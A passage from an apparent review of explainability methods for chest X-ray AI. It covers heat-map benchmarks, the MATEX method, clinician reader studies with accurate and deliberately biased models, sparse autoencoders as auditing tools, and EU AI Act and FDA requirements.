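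The same test should be repeated for each hospital and patient group. An SAE's errors may be larger for children if most training patients were adults, and an inactive feature would then be weaker evidence for a child than for an adult. Feature labels should also be scored separately for each hospital and group, since a feature that tracks pneumothorax at one hospital might track the look of bedside X-rays at another.

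### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Nobody has much experience with mechanistic explanations in hospitals, but there is a lot of research on heat maps. They and similar methods appear in 37 of the 51 studies with clinicians that Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

The CheXlocalize benchmark tests whether heat maps highlight the right part of a chest X-ray. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding on CheXpert test images, and three others outlined the same findings as a human comparison. Researchers compared these outlines with heat maps that seven methods produced from ensembles of 30 networks. They measured the overlap with the reference outline (the shared area divided by the combined area) and the hit rate (how often the brightest point fell inside the outline).

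Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average overlap was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small and irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. For devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. For atelectasis and consolidation, however, the heat maps overlapped better than the second group of radiologists did. Both can have vague borders, so radiologists may disagree about where to draw the outline.

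A heat map with a low score may still be accurate. The benchmark measures whether a map is plausible, meaning that it agrees with a radiologist, rather than whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used. If a network recognises patients with devices partly by the look of a bedside X-ray, a faithful map could highlight something other than the device.

Making explanations look more clinical can make them less faithful. Imran, Lee and Lee (2026) present *MATEX*, a heat-map method for models that match images to text. It finds phrases such as "left lower lung" in the report and strengthens the heat map in that region. If the original map highlights the space between the lungs, MATEX shifts it towards the lung. This could hide from a developer that the model was relying on the wrong area.

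We can estimate the size of the shift from the published formula. Leaving out a smaller attention term, MATEX multiplies the original map by roughly

0.5 + 0.35 + 0.2 M

M is 1 outside the region named in the report and can reach 3.5 inside it. With 0.35, a typical setting for areas where the model's layers agree, the multiplier therefore rises from 1.05 to 1.55, so the report's wording can make a region look almost 50% more important without any change in the model. One of the paper's examples also places the "right apex" in the right half of the image, although X-rays normally show the patient's right lung on the left. If the software does this too, it makes the wrong lung look more important.

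Researchers could make the same mistake with SAEs by choosing the dictionary whose features most resemble radiological concepts. A dictionary that includes the undesirable patterns the model has learned is more useful for finding faults.

### Do explanations help doctors notice a faulty model?

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment in which Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and their colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure and received a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half also saw heat maps. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

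Without a model, the participants were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heat maps. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps didn't help participants recover the lost accuracy, even when they clearly highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

The small gain with accurate models is also weak evidence that the heat maps improved anyone's judgement. Consider a simpler task in which a doctor accepts or rejects a model's advice. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, and the doctor accepts a share a of the right advice and b of the wrong advice, then

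accuracy = p a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If an explanation makes a doctor 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, its effect on the doctor's accuracy depends on how often the model is right. With a model that is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. With one that is right 40% of the time, it falls by 1 point. Experiments should therefore report the changes in acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, because accuracy can rise even when the explanation only makes doctors more trusting.

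In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to review 80 chest X-rays each with suggestions from an AI. None of the participants were specialist radiologists, the intended users of many of these models. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was.

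Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants liked the written explanations best, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although all the suggestions came from the same classifier.

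Correct explanations could also mislead. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate, participants given written explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than those given no explanation. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a hazy area in the lung while the AI suggests the wrong cause. Combining text with a heat map helped when accurate explanations accompanied correct advice and when poor explanations accompanied wrong advice.

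Metzger and colleagues suggest presenting SAE features to doctors in the health record as a flowchart or a written explanation, with an indicator of uncertainty. The problem with this, and with any plan to show doctors SAE features, is that every feature in a list such as "interstitial edema" and "enlarged heart" could be correct while the diagnosis is wrong.

Other experiments mostly point the same way. The table shows several that Ud Din and colleagues describe:

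| Participants | Explanation added to the AI's advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Heat map | Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with advice and 88.5% with a heat map too |
| 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer | Increasing amounts of detail | Accuracy was lower than with the simplest advice |
| 45 emergency physicians treating real patients | Heat map | They didn't change their diagnoses |
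| 92 radiologists | Heat map, with or without numerical attributes | They relied on wrong advice just as much |
| 16 clinicians | Similar earlier cases | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |

The neurosurgeons' additional gain from heat maps was not statistically significant, and when the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. Showing doctors similar cases, or arguments for and against a diagnosis, looks more promising, perhaps because they have to compare alternatives. But the evidence comes from small studies. The largest study of counterfactual images found them better than heat maps, but its 118 participants weren't medical experts.

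Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong advice. Two found an improvement, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. In a broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured it, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

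As of October 2026, no published reader study appears to have tested explanations from SAEs or activation patching. Ud Din and colleagues list 33 explanation methods in studies published up to November 2025, and neither is among them. The most similar method listed is probably TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept influences a prediction and appears in three studies. The radiologist who reviewed SAE-Rad's reports judged the text but did not assess whether seeing the features helped. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, but it compares kinds of written output, such as a list of possible diagnoses and a chain of thought.

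A useful first study could give radiologists reports from a medical VLM, some with errors caused by a known shortcut. One group would see only the report, another would also see the features that affected each sentence in that patient's case, and a third would instead see equally plausible features chosen at random. If radiologists reject more wrong sentences with the real features than with the random ones, and don't reject more correct sentences, the explanation helps.

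### Validate, simplify or audit?

These disappointing results support the view that medicine should rely on validation instead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and that thorough testing is a better safeguard. Doctors already use drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood if trials show that they work. Trials also measure what matters to patients, while a bad model can still have a faithful explanation.

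But validation covers only the groups someone thought to test, and internal analysis could suggest others, such as pneumothorax patients without drains. This is probably the best argument for doing both.

Others want models that don't need a separate explanation. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then amount to the model itself. She also disputed the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

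*MedicalPatchNet* partly supports her. It is a chest X-ray classifier that bases its predictions on separate image patches, so users can see how much each patch contributed. Its average AUC for the ten CheXlocalize findings is 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. For all 14 CheXpert categories, however, it is 0.902 compared with 0.911, and sensitivity is 3.5 percentage points lower. A different threshold might recover some of that sensitivity but would probably cause more false alarms. Like heat maps, the patch scores don't show what the network recognised.

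It is harder to build a report writer this way. SAE-Rad comes close, but not everything in its reports comes from the image features.

Metzger and colleagues describe SAEs as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools", which can suggest how a model might fail but can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Even an audit needs reliable labels. Because one physician might name a feature "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", they recommend keeping all the raters' labels and reporting how often they agree. They also want hospitals to share the cost. At March 2026 prices, they estimate that training one SAE for a large language model might cost $1,000–4,000 in computing, and comparing several settings could easily cost more than $10,000. That is small compared with the cost of a clinical trial, so cost alone isn't a good reason to skip an audit.

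Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have helped researchers find unexpected features, but nobody has yet shown that SAEs help radiologists make better decisions.

### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats most software that interprets medical images as high-risk, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output.

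Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account where available. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but this right applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage of patients but not diagnosis from images in general.

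These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

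In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from medical device regulation if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software that analyses medical images from this exemption, even if its recommendations are well explained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore regulates image-reading software as a device. FDA guidance, which is not legally binding, calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that companies describe their model and data and report performance for relevant patient subgroups.

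Neither the AI Act nor this FDA guidance requires a company to identify features, trace circuits or intervene on a model's activations. A company could include evidence from these methods in its technical documentation, for example to explain why it tested pneumothorax detection separately in patients without drains. It would still have to report how well the model did on those patients.
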